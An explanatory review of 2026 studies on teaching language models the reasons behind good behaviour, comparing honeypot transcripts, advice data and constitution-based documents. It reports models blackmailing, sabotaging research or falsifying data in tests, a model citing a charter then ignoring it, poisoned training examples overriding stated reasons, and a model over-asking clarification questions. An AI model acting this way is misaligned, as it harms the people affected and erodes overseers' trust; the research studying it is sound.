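*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) puts the reasons in the assistant's answers. Its tests were honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average.

The researchers first generated similar situations and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new transcripts with instructions added to the prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They again kept only the transcripts in which the model behaved well, and removed the instructions before training. With the best instructions, the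 rate fell to about 3 percent.

The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets, but the instructed answers dealt more actively with ethics. In one instructed answer, an assistant that could falsify performance data works through its duties and plans to document the situation and challenge the unfair measure openly. In an answer from the first set, an assistant rejects sabotage because it would compromise its integrity, but says much more about its goals and its rival's failings. The first set therefore also contained reasons, but they were fewer and less developed. The reasons appeared in the visible answers, since the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning.

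A third dataset was even more effective per token, although it looked less like the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. In one example, a user who protects a power grid from cyberattacks wants automated defenses to act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why more people should take part in that decision, and suggests first finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Only 3 million tokens of such advice reduced the rate to about 1 percent, while it took about 85 million tokens of the honeypot transcripts to do the same.

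The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. This result matters more than the low scores, because a developer can train a model to pass a particular test. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included the honeypot data, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 on has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but those models' training changed in many ways at once.

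### Better reasons or better writing?

Language models wrote nearly all of the training text in both studies. A developer can therefore produce millions of words of explanation without raters, but it becomes hard to know what a model learned from the text, because an answer with better reasons may also have better advice, a calmer tone or clearer prose.

The advice dataset shows the difficulty. Claude drafted each answer with instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of Claude then read its relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent, hardly better than with no training. Leaving out a different step, which improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2 percent.

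So the quality of the answers matters a lot, but the rewriting could have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons for them. A better test would keep each recommendation the same and compare two equally polished answers, one with reasons and one without. Another test would attach equally polished reasons to the wrong recommendations, as Just and colleagues did when they shuffled explanations among preference pairs.

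Some evidence suggests that what training text says about values matters, not only how well it is written. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, had Claude Opus 5 write two collections of advice and stories, each of about 45 million tokens. One drew on Anthropic's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. The writing process was otherwise nearly identical. Small add-ons trained on the constitution text made models better at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers, while add-ons trained on the handbook text made them worse. But the constitution text combined rules, reasons and examples of good conduct, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

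OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) described an experiment in which content made less difference. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. After further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, the two copies did about equally well on most chat tests, and at least as well on those tests as a copy trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that the documents may have helped by making the subject more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The documents were fictional scenarios rather than explanations of a spec, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. But it means that comparing against a model trained without such documents isn't enough to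 show that a particular reason helped.

Models can also improve broadly through rewards for good behavior. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved results on dozens of tests, including some far from the training subjects. Good behavior in new situations therefore does not by itself show that a model learned from reasons.

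### Examples that contradict the reasons

Baines and colleagues also built a test that separates two motives more cleanly, comparable to the swapped colors in the ReCouPLe study. In an invented world of trading ships, a model assigns crews to voyages, either by picking the cheapest crew or by following a charter whose rules share out the work regardless of cost. The researchers trained each model on 190 million tokens about one of these motives, then on 8,192 assignments consistent with both. In new cases where the two motives led to different crews, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

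The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that clearly favored the other motive. The charter model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

This is more reasonable than it looks, because the other 98 percent of the assignments fit both motives and so don't favor either, while the 164 all favor the same one. A new employee who had read the charter but saw the office ignore it whenever following it cost money might draw the same conclusion. But developers write down the reasons partly to protect the model from mistakes in the examples, and here the reasons gave little protection.

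The documents gave more protection in the email test. When 2 percent of the training examples for Qwen2.5 showed behavior that the spec opposes, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6 to 31 percent in the model trained on the documents, but was 65 percent in the model that was not. At 20 percent, the documents no longer kept the rate below the model's original rate. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only when 80 percent of the examples were bad. Li and colleagues had reported a flatter curve for Qwen2.5, but Baines and colleagues point out that it began at about 50 percent, although the main result for the same training was 5 percent.

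After the 2 percent change, the charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before. In a version with reinforcement learning, the model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash and found a milder form of this problem. Early models could list the traits they had read about but didn't reliably show them. Example conversations worked more dependably than documents, which improved results on most tests only after weeks of failed attempts.

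The same team found that a model can learn a good rule without learning its limits. They wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote sensible examples of this. But nearly every example called for a question, so the model didn't learn when not to ask one. It began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team's most successful document explained how to trade traits off against each other and when not to follow them, though they didn't test how much those explanations helped.
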